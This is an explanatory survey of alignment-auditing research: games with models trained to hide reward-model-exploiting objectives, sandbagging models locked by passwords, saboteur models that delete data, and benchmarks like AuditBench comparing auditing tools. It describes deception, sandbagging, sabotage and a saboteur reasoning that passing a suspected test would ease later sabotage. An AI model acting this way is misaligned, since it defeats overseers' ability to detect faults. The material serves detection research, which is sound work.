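*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, March 2025) reports a game with four blue teams. The red team planted an objective related to reward models in Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model. A reward model is a separate model that imitates human ratings and supplies the score in reinforcement learning.

The red team first had a language model write articles, memos and paper abstracts about 52 invented biases of reward models, including the earlier example of a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training on these documents taught Haiku about the biases without making it act on them much. The red team then used fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to train it to exploit 47 of the 52.

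Besides the 47 biases it was trained on, the model began to exploit the other five and new ones that it read about in a prompt. It would not have done so if it had learned only 47 separate habits, so Marks and colleagues conclude that it had learned a general objective of doing whatever it believed reward models rate highly, even where users would not want it. They also trained it not to disclose this objective.

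The blue teams had about three days. They could first investigate the model freely, and then had to explain its habit of ending poems with a verse about the poem itself. To win, a team had to attribute the habit to reward-model biases and list more than 90% of them. The table shows how long each team took to discover that the model contained information about the biases, after which the rest was easy.

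| Team | Access | Decisive clue | Hours with someone at work | Total researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | weights, training data, SAEs | an SAE feature for reward-model biases | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | weights, training data, SAEs | a similar feature, found from a list of odd behaviours | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | weights and training data, no SAEs | mentions of reward models in the model's answers, then a keyword search | 6 | 10 |
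| 4 | the model's answers only | none | over 14 | over 70 |

The training data included a sample of 4.5 million pretraining texts, and about 450 of them, or one in 10,000, came from the invented documents. Someone reading texts at random would have needed to read about 10,000 to find one.

Team 1 was a single researcher, who gave the model a sentence about an AI with "potentially concerning behaviors" and looked at which SAE features were active. After examining almost 200 features, the researcher found one that was most active on the invented documents.

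Team 2 spent longer chatting with the model and noting its oddities, such as film recommendations at the end of unrelated answers. When they put a list of these oddities into one prompt, the eighth most active feature led the team to the documents.

Team 3 wrote the start of the model's answer, phrased as the model's private notes, and sampled hundreds of continuations. Some mentioned reward models and an Oxford study that the red team had invented as the source of the biases. The team was about to search the data for these terms when a different search, for two made-up people named in a training example, brought up one of the documents. This was luck, since the model that wrote the documents had happened to reuse one of the names, but the planned search would have worked as well.

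Team 4, a group of researchers from outside Anthropic, identified fewer than 15% of the behaviours. It came close at times, such as when it noticed that the model rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10. But it could not rule out that someone had trained in each odd habit separately, which the other teams could check in the data.

The number of researcher-hours each team needed is a poor measure of how much SAEs helped. Anthropic had planned only one team with SAEs, but split it after one member in New York solved the game before most of the members in California were awake. Team 1 was therefore the fastest partly because of how the team was split. Team 2 had the same tools but needed three times as many researcher-hours as Team 3, which had no SAEs.

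### What the autoencoder added to a search of the data

Afterwards, Marks and colleagues tested whether Team 1 had needed the SAE. They used a semantic search, in which a small separate model turns texts into vectors and finds those closest in meaning to a query. With Team 1's sentence as the query, one of the invented documents ranked 20th among the millions of texts. The search doesn't use the audited model, so it can't show what that model learned. Team 1's feature may likewise have responded only to the topic that the sentence and the documents shared, badly behaved AI.

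Keyword searches were less useful. Searching for "AI model" and "concerning behavior" worked, but most combinations of words describing a particular bias failed. An auditor also has to think of the right terms first.

The SAE did better than semantic search when the auditor had only an example of the behaviour. If the model puts chocolate in a savoury recipe, a semantic search with that recipe usually returns other recipes. The SAE features active on the recipe can include one for reward-model biases, because the model associates the behaviour with these biases. One such feature was active on 96% of the markers that open the assistant's turn, even in ordinary conversations. An auditor could find it without noticing any strange behaviour, by listing the 83 features that are active on more than 90% of these markers.

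Steering can then test whether a feature affects the behaviour, which a search of the data cannot do. Here, large changes to the features for biases had clear effects, but sometimes in the opposite direction to what the researchers expected, and they could not explain why.

The SAE linked a behaviour to the training texts behind it, while the search made those texts easier to find once an auditor could describe them. Both methods depended on documents that state the biases outright. A real fault may come from thousands of examples that each push the model slightly in one direction, with no text that explains the fault. Marks and colleagues also already knew the answer when they ran this comparison, so it doesn't show that a blue team would have picked the right recipe or marker to examine.

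They also briefly tried comparing the model at different stages of training. They found this ineffective, but did not pursue it far enough to be confident.

Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the model in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, using Llama 3.3 70B and the same invented documents, and released it for others to study. Having the original model write the user's side of a conversation produced information about the biases in 1.2% of samples, and having it continue a passage about the assistant did so in 11.4%. Both techniques need only the model's text, and both rates fell to nearly zero in the replication.

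One SAE feature still gave a hint, because it was active both where the model exploited several different biases and on the invented documents. Unlike the SAEs in the original game, this one had not been trained on the documents, so an auditor might not need to train a new SAE for every model. But the feature was also active on chemistry and other technical text, which makes it hard to recognize. Sheshadri and colleagues did not run a game with blue teams, so they don't know whether anyone would have found the feature useful.

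### Models that underperform on purpose

Each of the four teams in Anthropic's game had only one model, and it was faulty, so no team could raise a false alarm about a sound one. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, included sound models in its game.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied models that sandbag, or hide what they can do. Sandbagging matters because developers and governments use tests of dangerous skills to decide what safeguards a model needs. The red team submitted five models. Two of them, Cedar and Oak, did worse on some tasks unless the prompt contained a password, which let the red team prove that they still had the ability. Cedar underperformed on many tasks, and Oak only on computer-security puzzles. The other three were benign, though two of them had peculiarities, such as switching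 languages or using too many double negatives.

Narrow fine-tuning can be easy to notice, and the peculiarities kept the blue team from winning just by noticing it. The blue team could also consult Llama 3.1 8B, a weaker model it knew was benign.

In the first phase, the team had 160 person-hours but could not train the models. The second phase added 80 hours and allowed training. To classify a model correctly, the team had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for a sandbagger and at 50% or less for a benign model.

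| Model | Truth | Blue team's estimate, phase 1 | Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | sandbags on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | sandbags on security puzzles | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | benign | 95% | 95% |

The team classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Calling all five benign would have got three right. After the first phase, the team was confident that Cedar, which was not benign, was the only model fit to deploy. Taylor and colleagues think the scoring rules may have encouraged exaggerated estimates, but the team also ranked the models wrongly in that phase, rating all three benign models as far more suspect than Cedar.

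The most informative false alarm was Yew, a copy of the trusted reference model, Llama 3.1 8B, with extra layers that did nothing except make it look bigger. The blue team expected more from a model of that size and became suspicious when it repeated commands that had already failed. The same behaviour in the reference model would have seemed like an ordinary weakness.

Taylor and colleagues rated ten methods. They tried the three marked with an asterisk only after the game, when they knew which models were sandbagging.

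| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Reading transcripts, by hand and with AI tools | missed Cedar and raised many false alarms |
| Trying different prompts | unreliable, with false alarms |
| Having the model write the user's messages | unreliable |
| Deception probes | correctly high for Cedar, with false alarms |
| Sandbagging probes* | about as useful as deception probes |
| Adding random noise to activations* | possibly useful with great effort, with false alarms |
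| SAEs* | some suspicious features, but unclear whether a blue team could have won with them |
| Training on one example of the same task | restored full performance in both sandbaggers, with some false alarms |
| Training on an example of a different task | useful for Cedar but not for Oak |
| Training against refusals | no effect on the sandbaggers |

In the first phase, the blue team relied mainly on prompts. It expected a sandbagger to improve more than a benign model when the prompt changed. But benign models also improved, sometimes with prompts unrelated to the task, and different models responded to different prompts. The reference model was therefore little help in judging how much improvement was suspicious.

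The deception probes were better than the team believed. The team had trained them on statements that a model made while playing an honest or a dishonest character. Cedar's scores were clearly raised on many tasks, but the team did not trust them enough to change its verdict. The team had reason to be cautious, since double negatives set off the probes in Baobab and Oak. Maple's scores also looked high, but only because the team had compared them with a small set of ordinary conversations, and they no longer looked high against a larger set.

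In one check of the probes that did work, the team told each model to underperform and looked at whether the probe's score rose. The score did not rise for Oak, so the team rightly ignored that probe. This is small-scale fault seeding, because the auditors planted a known fault to test the probe before using it.

Training was the most effective method. The team fine-tuned the suspect model on one correct solution to a task, written by a stronger model. A single example teaches little, so a large improvement suggests that the ability was already there. Cedar improved strongly on many tasks, and the team changed its mind. The team ran out of time before it could try this on Oak's security puzzles or on Yew at all. Later tests showed that the training would have raised Oak's score on the puzzles by about 35 percentage points, while the password raised it by only 13. The training therefore also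 taught Oak something new, so the size of a gain is an unreliable measure of how much a model was holding back.

Benign models also improved, including Baobab, which gained 10 points on difficult science questions, so the team kept suspecting it. All the models could improve at noughts and crosses because the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by copying the moves in the example.

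A false alarm of this kind does no harm if the tester only wants to know what the model can do, because the tester can train every model on an example and measure its performance afterwards, whether or not it was sandbagging. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* argues that detection is still useful because a model that sandbags may be deceptive in other ways. This training also requires permission, which outside testers often lack, and a correct solution, which many open-ended tasks don't have.

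Such results depend heavily on how hard the red team tries. In an earlier trial with simpler models, the blue team caught one of two sandbagging models and raised no false alarms. Taylor and colleagues had only ten models and one blue team in all, and they give no error rates for any method. AuditBench, a larger collection of models with planted behaviours, allows more systematic comparisons with automated auditors.

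### Clear evidence lost in an average

Anthropic has also tested the audit it runs on its models before release. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues describe a game with five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5. They trained three to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, but not to hide it. The other two were benign.

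An automated auditor first held about 2,100 conversations with each model, based on about 700 instructions. It scored every transcript for several kinds of bad behaviour, averaged the scores and wrote a summary report on each model. A researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to judge all five models.

He classified every model correctly. He gave each saboteur a more than 97% chance of trying to sabotage the company, and each benign model a less than 50% chance. The automated summaries and average scores flagged only one saboteur, the one trained to do as much damage as possible.

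The automated auditor had already found the evidence against the other two. One saboteur's written reasoning stated that its hidden goal was to sabotage Anthropic. The scores and summaries of individual transcripts almost always showed such cases, but the system lost this information when it combined thousands of them.

An example with invented numbers shows how an average can do this. Suppose that the auditor scores transcripts from 1 to 10, and that 20 of a saboteur's 2,100 transcripts score 9 while the rest average 2. The overall average is

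$$\frac{20\times 9+2{,}080\times 2}{2{,}100}\approx 2.07$$

A benign model that is slightly erratic everywhere and averages 2.1 looks worse. Someone who sorts the transcripts by score and reads the top 20 sees the difference at once, and the human auditor did essentially this. One of the most useful scores for sorting measured bizarre behaviour rather than sabotage.

Programmers rarely overlook a single failure in software tests, because the program that runs the tests lists each failure separately. One failed test among 2,100 is enough to make a programmer investigate. An audit of a language model uses prompts written to provoke bad behaviour, so even a sound model produces many transcripts that look bad, and a plain list of failures would be too long to read.

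Even the benign models among the five misbehaved more than the released Sonnet 4.5, which made this worse. Treutlein and colleagues say that the averages would have exposed all three saboteurs if the benign models had behaved as well as the released one. The result is therefore more useful as a warning about averages than as an estimate of how often the automated audit fails.

Reading the worst transcripts would not reveal every fault. When a model deliberately underperforms in ways that look like honest mistakes, there may be no single transcript that shows it. AISI's auditors read many of Cedar's transcripts and found nothing suspicious. In such cases an auditor needs averages, such as the model's average performance on the same tasks under different conditions. Treutlein and colleagues report that their automated auditors don't yet do this kind of investigation well.

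### When the fault can respond to the test

All of these games depend on the assumption that a model behaves during the audit much as it would in use. Two kinds of problems in ordinary software show how that assumption can fail.

Programmers call a bug that disappears when they look for it a heisenbug, after the physicist Werner Heisenberg. Suppose two parts of a program run at the same time and each adds 1 to a counter. If both read the value 5 before either has written its result, both write 6, and one addition is lost. A programmer who adds a line to print the counter may slow one part just enough that it reads the counter after the other has written to it, and the bug disappears. The fault in Anthropic's compiler described earlier was similar, since it could depend on whether debugging tools were on.

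Other software is deliberately written to detect a test and behave differently during it. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had installed software in diesel cars that detected emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and turned the emission controls fully on only during those tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Repeating the laboratory test would have produced the same clean result. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring the exhaust of cars on the road.

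A heisenbug disappears or changes when a debugger disturbs the program. Without the debugger, the failure is as common in testing as in normal use, so a lighter tool or more runs will help. Repeating the same test does not help if the software can detect that it is being tested.

The effect on a passed test can be calculated. Let $p$ be the chance, before testing, that a model has a certain fault, and let $s$ be the chance that a model with the fault passes every test. If a model without the fault always passes, then

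$$P(\text{fault}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{p\,s}{p\,s+(1-p)}$$

Suppose $p$ is 10% and the fault shows on 5% of prompts. After 100 passed tests, $s$ is $0.95^{100}$, or 0.6%, and the chance of a fault falls to about 0.07%. If a faulty model recognizes every test and behaves well, $s$ is 1 and the chance stays at 10%. If the tester thinks there is a 50% chance that a faulty model can do this, 100 passes lower the chance of a fault to 5.3%, and further passes on the same kind of test will hardly lower it.

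Taylor and colleagues cite evidence that advanced language models can notice when someone is evaluating them and behave differently. In one example, the auditor posed as an employee and pressed one of Anthropic's saboteur models to release another model without permission. In its written reasoning, the saboteur considered whether the request was real or a test, and noted that refusing could earn trust and make later sabotage easier. It then refused, so anyone who read only the answer would have recorded a pass.

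Like the Volkswagen cars, a sandbagging model looks safer in testing than it is. The cars did better in the test than on the road, while a sandbagging model does worse in the test, because a low score on a test of dangerous skills is reassuring.

Investigators can search a car's software for the code that recognizes a test. A neural network has no such line of code, and training might make it react to tests without anyone intending it. Auditors can make their prompts more like real use, monitor the model after release, or use methods that rely less on the model's cooperation, such as probes and training on a worked example. Treutlein and colleagues did not train their saboteurs to recognize audits, so their result is weak evidence about models that can. They recommend measuring how reliably a model can tell an audit from real use, which would give auditors a better estimate of $s$.

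## Automated auditors and the tools that help them

Studies of fault localization usually score a method by how high it ranks the faulty line. They assume that a programmer who reaches that line will recognize the fault. Audits of language models depend on a similar assumption, but an auditor can miss the significance of the right clue even when a tool finds it. Software researchers were the first to test the assumption, and they tested it on people.

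### Programmers with a ranked list

In *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?*, Parnin and Orso (2011) gave 34 graduate students two programs to debug, with up to 30 minutes for each. One was a version of Tetris in which square blocks rose when the player rotated them. The other was NanoXML, a library that reads XML files, in which a correctly closed tag caused an error about mismatched tags. The tool listed suspicious lines ranked by Tarantula score, and clicking on an entry opened the code at that line.

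In the main experiment, 24 students formed two groups. One used the list for Tetris and the other used it for NanoXML. These are the average times in minutes and seconds:

| Task | With the list | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Tetris | 12:42 | 14:14 |
| Tetris, only the ten students who finished both tasks | 8:51 | 14:28 |
| NanoXML | 20:16 | 22:30 |

Only the difference in the middle row is statistically significant. It is weak evidence by itself, because Parnin and Orso chose those ten students after seeing everyone's results, but the list had also helped with Tetris in an earlier trial. The list did not help significantly with NanoXML, the harder task, possibly because the NanoXML error came with a record of the functions active at the time, which already gave students a place to start.

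Parnin and Orso then changed the rankings for some of the remaining ten students, moving the faulty Tetris line from 7th place to 35th and the faulty NanoXML line from 83rd to 16th. Neither change had a significant effect, and the students with the better NanoXML ranking were slower on average. Ten people are too few to rule out a modest effect. The logs show that most students jumped around the list, looking for lines that fitted their own idea of the fault, which may explain why the rank mattered so little. Four students with the worsened Tetris ranking still reached the faulty function through another of its lines, which was ranked third.

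The main explanation is that people seldom recognize a fault by looking at it. Parnin and Orso call the assumption that they do "perfect bug understanding". Of ten students who clicked on the faulty line, only one stopped using the tool there, and the other nine kept using it for another ten minutes on average. The faulty condition in the markup function would also be hard to recognize, because it looks correct at first glance.

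Students wanted to see the values of variables and why a line was on the list. Searching the list using their own ideas could also have helped, since a search for "colon" or "prefix" would have put the faulty NanoXML line among the first five results. *Enlightened Debugging* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2018), a later project that included Orso, replaced the bare ranking with an interactive tool that uses the programmer's feedback.

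### The first auditing agents

A similar experiment is hard to run with human auditors of language models, because skilled auditors are scarce and nobody can play the same auditing game twice without already knowing the answer. Researchers can run an AI agent on the same game many times, with no memory of earlier attempts, and measure how much a tool raises its success rate.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes three agents. The first investigates a model using chat, searches of the training data and interpretability tools. In the game about reward-model biases that three of the four human teams had won, this agent won 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on its first hypothesis, so the researchers ran many copies in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, which raised the win rate to 42%.

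Each copy fails 87% of the time, so if their successes were independent, at least one of four would find the answer 43% of the time ($1-0.87^4=0.43$). Many copies should therefore produce the right answer more than 42% of the time, unless they all tend to get stuck on the same ideas about what is wrong. Some of the remaining failures may come from the combining step, where an agent has to pick out the right finding from many wrong ones.

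Anthropic's second agent writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher names. In 88% of runs, its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The third agent holds hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but only by producing many suspicious transcripts for a person to review.

The interpretability tools and a semantic search of the training data were key to winning the game. However, Anthropic had also used that game to develop the investigator, which may have inflated the result. The game also has only one faulty model, and a comparison of tools needs many more.

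### Fifty-six models with something to hide

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most conversations, while others appear only in particular contexts. For example, one model praises everything Anthropic researchers show it but treats other users normally, and another fakes solutions to impossible programming tasks by writing code that fits only the tests.

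The researchers made four versions of each behaviour by combining two ways of planting it with two ways of training the model to hide it. They planted it with either 3,000 example conversations or 40,000 invented documents about a model that behaves this way. They taught concealment by training the model on answers from which another model had removed any admission of the behaviour. The stricter form of this training, known as KTO, also penalized the original admissions.

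The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could always chat with the suspect model, and in most experiments it had one other tool. With 13 sets of tools and 16 runs for each model, the planned total was 11,648 investigations. At the end of each investigation, the agent made ten guesses and succeeded if any of them described the hidden behaviour.

| Tools | Success rate |
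|---|---|
| chat only | 35.5% |
| a helper model writes the openings of texts, and the suspect continues them | 58.0% |
| a helper model sets up conversations, and the suspect writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| a helper model writes questions and the first words of the suspect's answers | 51.6% |
| the same three techniques without a helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| transcripts from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
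| steering the suspect towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to weights or activations. They outperform the same techniques without a helper because they try more prompts, and more varied ones, with up to 100 in a single call.

The interpretability tools helped mainly with easier targets. On models trained on documents and given the milder concealment training, the five white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained on conversations, they made almost no difference. The best two were prefill steering, which pushes the audited model's activations in a direction that tends to bring out confessions, and activation oracles, which are models trained to describe another model's activations in words. Each beat plain chat on eight of the 14 behaviours. Sparse autoencoders helped little on average.

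All 56 models have a hidden behaviour, so the benchmark does not measure false alarms. The only penalty for a tool that makes every model look suspicious is lost time.

### Why good evidence does not always help

Sheshadri and colleagues also ran each tool on the models without the agent and had a language model judge whether the output contained evidence of the hidden behaviour. Some tools did well on this test but did not improve the agent's results, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap. Hindsight may explain part of this gap, because in one version of the test the judge knew the hidden behaviour and the agent did not. The investigation transcripts suggest three other causes.

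Agents make too little use of good tools. An agent that could have the suspect model write the user's messages typically did so only five to ten times before returning to ordinary chat, even when told to use the tool often. When it could choose the first words of the suspect's answer, it often chose words the suspect would probably have written anyway.

Tools can also distract agents. Models steered towards honesty often confess to faults they do not have, and the agent then spends its time on the false confession. Agents with Petri's transcripts identified the model that defers to mistaken users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17. But they identified the model that withholds information to protect animals in only 37 runs, down from 60, because they relied on the transcripts and explored less for themselves. The weakest students in Parnin and Orso's study behaved similarly, working through the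 list almost line by line while the others skipped around.

Finally, an agent may have the evidence but not understand it. When an agent audited the model that fakes its programming solutions, the SAE tool listed features for the input and output formats of programming contests. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code, and never tested for the specific trick. Sheshadri and colleagues describe this on their blog as a difficulty in verifying evidence. The paper says more precisely that it is hard to think of the right hypothesis among so many possibilities, though easy to check it.

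In a more successful case, the audited model was sceptical of AI regulation only when discussing specific laws. Agents limited to chat rarely raised the subject. The SAE tool listed features for AI governance, regulation and criticism of governments, which led some agents to ask about AI policy until they noticed that the model opposed regulation of AI but not of other fields. In an earlier version of the paper, the agent found the bias in 3 of 16 runs with the SAE tool and in none without it. In the revised version, it found the bias in 8 runs with the tool and 1 without.

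A small calculation shows why a better tool may achieve so little. Let $u$ be the chance that the agent uses the tool enough, $e$ the chance that the output then contains the evidence, and $r$ the chance that the agent draws the right conclusion from it. Ignoring other routes to the answer, the success rate is

$$P(\text{success})=u\cdot e\cdot r$$

With $u=0.7$, $e=0.9$ and $r=0.5$, this is about 32%. A perfect tool ($e=1$) would raise it only to 35%. With the original tool, an agent that drew the right conclusion three times out of four ($r=0.75$) would raise it to 47%.

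Tool-using agents outside auditing have the same problem. *Lightweight Tool Probing* (2026) divides their failures in much the same way: the agent never investigated a tool, investigated it but got no usable evidence, or got evidence but did not apply it. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) reports that models that judge a proposed action well often do worse when they have to investigate and act themselves, because they stop investigating too early or act too soon.

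### What the auditor reads first

An auditor's results can also depend on the background material it can read. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Audit tools of the trade* using Petri, in which the auditor invents a scenario and plays everyone in it except the suspect. Three judge models then score the suspect's behaviour from 1 to 10. In some audits, the auditor could read the code of a real software project. Other researchers had found that this makes scenarios more realistic. In other audits, it could read records of how the suspect had behaved on a related benchmark.

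The table gives the average scores for reward hacking, which here means that the suspect uses an unintended workaround on an impossible programming task. Nearly every score is based on 20 audits.

| Auditor and suspect | No extra material | Real code | Benchmark records |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol audits DeepSeek V4 Flash | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol audits Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
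| Grok 4.5 audits DeepSeek V4 Flash | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Grok 4.5 audits Grok 4.5 | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |

With no extra material, Grok 4.5 scored 1.7 or 4.8, depending on which model audited it. Adding the benchmark records, which came with a short summary of the benchmark, raised every score. In a follow-up experiment, the summary alone produced most of the increase, probably by showing the auditor what kind of trap to build. Most of the increase therefore did not come from the auditor learning the audited model's habits.

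The real code lowered the scores wherever they weren't already too low to drop. It may have restricted the auditor to less tempting scenarios, or the suspect may cheat less when a task looks real. If the second explanation is right, the lower score is the more accurate one, but the experiment can't distinguish between the two. When Slater and colleagues repeated the test with another team's instructions for provoking reward hacking, the code still lowered the scores in three of the four pairs, but the records no longer had an effect. Neither kind of material had a consistent effect on sycophancy or on compliance with harmful requests.

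A Petri score therefore depends on the auditor and its instructions as well as the model being tested. A regression test that uses these scores needs the same auditor, instructions and judges for both versions of the model. Otherwise, a difference caused by a new auditor could look like a change in the model.

### Amplifying a bias before the audit

Another way to help an auditor is to modify the model being audited so that a rare behaviour becomes common. In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) trained two small models to have a hidden preference, one for owls and one for the soft drink Fanta. Each model expressed its preference when asked about favourite animals or drinks, but rarely otherwise.

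Their method needs the original model from which the suspect came. They freeze the original and attach a cartridge, a small set of trainable numbers that acts like an invisible text before every prompt. Using 5,000 ordinary prompts, they train the cartridge to minimize

$$L=\mathbb{E}_x\left[D\big(p_{\text{suspect}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,p_{\text{original+cartridge}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\right]$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, so that the original with its cartridge imitates the suspect. The cartridge has about 4 million numbers and the model about 3 billion, so the imitation has to be crude. It captures the part of the difference that is most consistent across prompts and leaves out much of the rest.

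Talaei and colleagues argue that this is why the bias grows. Suppose that, on an unrelated prompt, the hidden preference raises the score for "Fanta" by 1.0, while many small side effects of training together lower it by 0.8. The net change is 0.2, too little to notice. If the cartridge learns the whole preference but only a quarter of the side effects, the net change is $1.0-0.2=0.8$, four times as large. An adapter with enough capacity to copy everything would also produce a net change of 0.2.

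They then gave the original with its cartridge to two automated auditors, Petri and the AuditBench agent. The table shows the share of 30 sessions in which each auditor found the preference. For comparison, it includes imitations by a larger add-on called LoRA and by a fully retrained copy of the original.

| Model under audit | Owls, Petri | Owls, AuditBench agent | Fanta, Petri | Fanta, AuditBench agent |
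|---|---|---|---|---|
| the suspect itself | 37% | 13% | 33% | 17% |
| original with cartridge | 70% | 30% | 100% | 67% |
| original with LoRA | 10% | 6% | 47% | 20% |
| fully retrained copy | 17% | 11% | 47% | 40% |

The larger imitations learned the preference for Fanta too, and named it in at least 70% of answers to direct questions. They had also learned not to mention the preference in other answers, so the auditors often missed it.

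The cartridge had an advantage here because it acts on the model in much the same way as an instruction, and Talaei and colleagues had planted each preference by training the model to behave as if it had read a hidden instruction. They credit part of the result to this match. The method also worked on a second family of models and after further training, but it might work less well on a bias from ordinary training data. Talaei and colleagues had also told Petri to look for preferences, which its usual scenarios do not cover.

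### Whether looking inside is worth it

In AuditBench, prompting with a helper model beat every white-box tool, and in the earlier version of the paper it found the bias against AI regulation in all 16 runs. These results suggest that interpretability adds little to an audit. But interpretability may matter most for behaviour that is rarely triggered, because an auditor who only reads answers can't recognize something that never appears in them.

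The regulation bias partly supports this reply, since chat almost never revealed it, while activation oracles found it in 14 of 16 runs. But a rare trigger is not enough to give interpretability the advantage. The model that flatters Anthropic researchers is an equally good test, and none of the white-box tools helped there. Having the suspect model write the user's messages worked in at least 15 of 16 runs, because it wrote messages from people who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then claimed to work there too.

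AuditBench also let the agent use two white-box tools, the SAE tool and the activation oracles, only on 50 general prompts that the researchers had chosen in advance. A feature for flattering Anthropic's staff may well be inactive on all 50. By contrast, the agent could give the helper models hints about what to try next. In the human auditing game, the researcher who won fastest chose a sentence to match a suspicion and then looked at which features it activated, a method AuditBench doesn't test.

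The advantage of the prompting tools depends on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Having the suspect model continue texts succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups trained on documents, which had learned to write such texts. The four groups are equal in size, so the overall rate of 58.0% implies an average of only about 31% on the two groups trained on conversations, below the 35.5% that chat alone achieves across all models. The technique can still work on models trained only on conversations. Treutlein and colleagues tried it on one such saboteur, which their human auditor had not done. Given the opening words "The next time I'm deployed," the model continued with a plan to insert vulnerabilities.

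Anthropic's investigator and the agents that compared two versions of a model using activation differences also provide evidence that access to a model's internals helps auditors, but in both cases narrow training had probably left an unusually clear trace. Talaei and colleagues' results show that auditors who read only a model's answers miss many rarely triggered biases. Their remedy uses next-token probabilities and does not interpret anything inside the model, so it supports comparing a suspect model with its original more than it supports using sparse autoencoders.

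The results therefore favour trying prompts first for behaviour that varied prompts can bring out. Examining the model's internals when prompts fail is a plausible next step, but the evidence for it comes from a handful of planted behaviours. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) warns that such results vary with how a model was trained and may not carry over to behaviour that arose naturally. The agent's ability also matters, as Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap between tools and agents may narrow as agents improve, and Haiku 4.5 is much less capable than the best models of late 2026.

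AuditBench contained one fault that nobody had planted. After the first experiments, Sheshadri and colleagues had a language model scan 11,060 transcripts for unexpected behaviour. In 2,240 of them, about a fifth, the audited model had finished its answer and then invented the user's reply. All but five of these transcripts came from models with the stricter concealment training, so the researchers checked the data for that stage. On average, 11.2% of its training pairs had a user's message where the model's answer should have been. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and repeated all the experiments. In the worst affected model, the share of flagged answers fell from 66.3% to 0.6%, and the remaining flags were false alarms.

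Reading the answers and comparing the groups was enough to trace this fault to its source without any interpretability tool, but the fault was very common. The scan had also flagged other odd behaviours, which appeared less than 1% of the time when Sheshadri and colleagues tried to reproduce them with about 17,000 further samples. They think these behaviours may have been chance outputs, though they could not rule out subtler faults.
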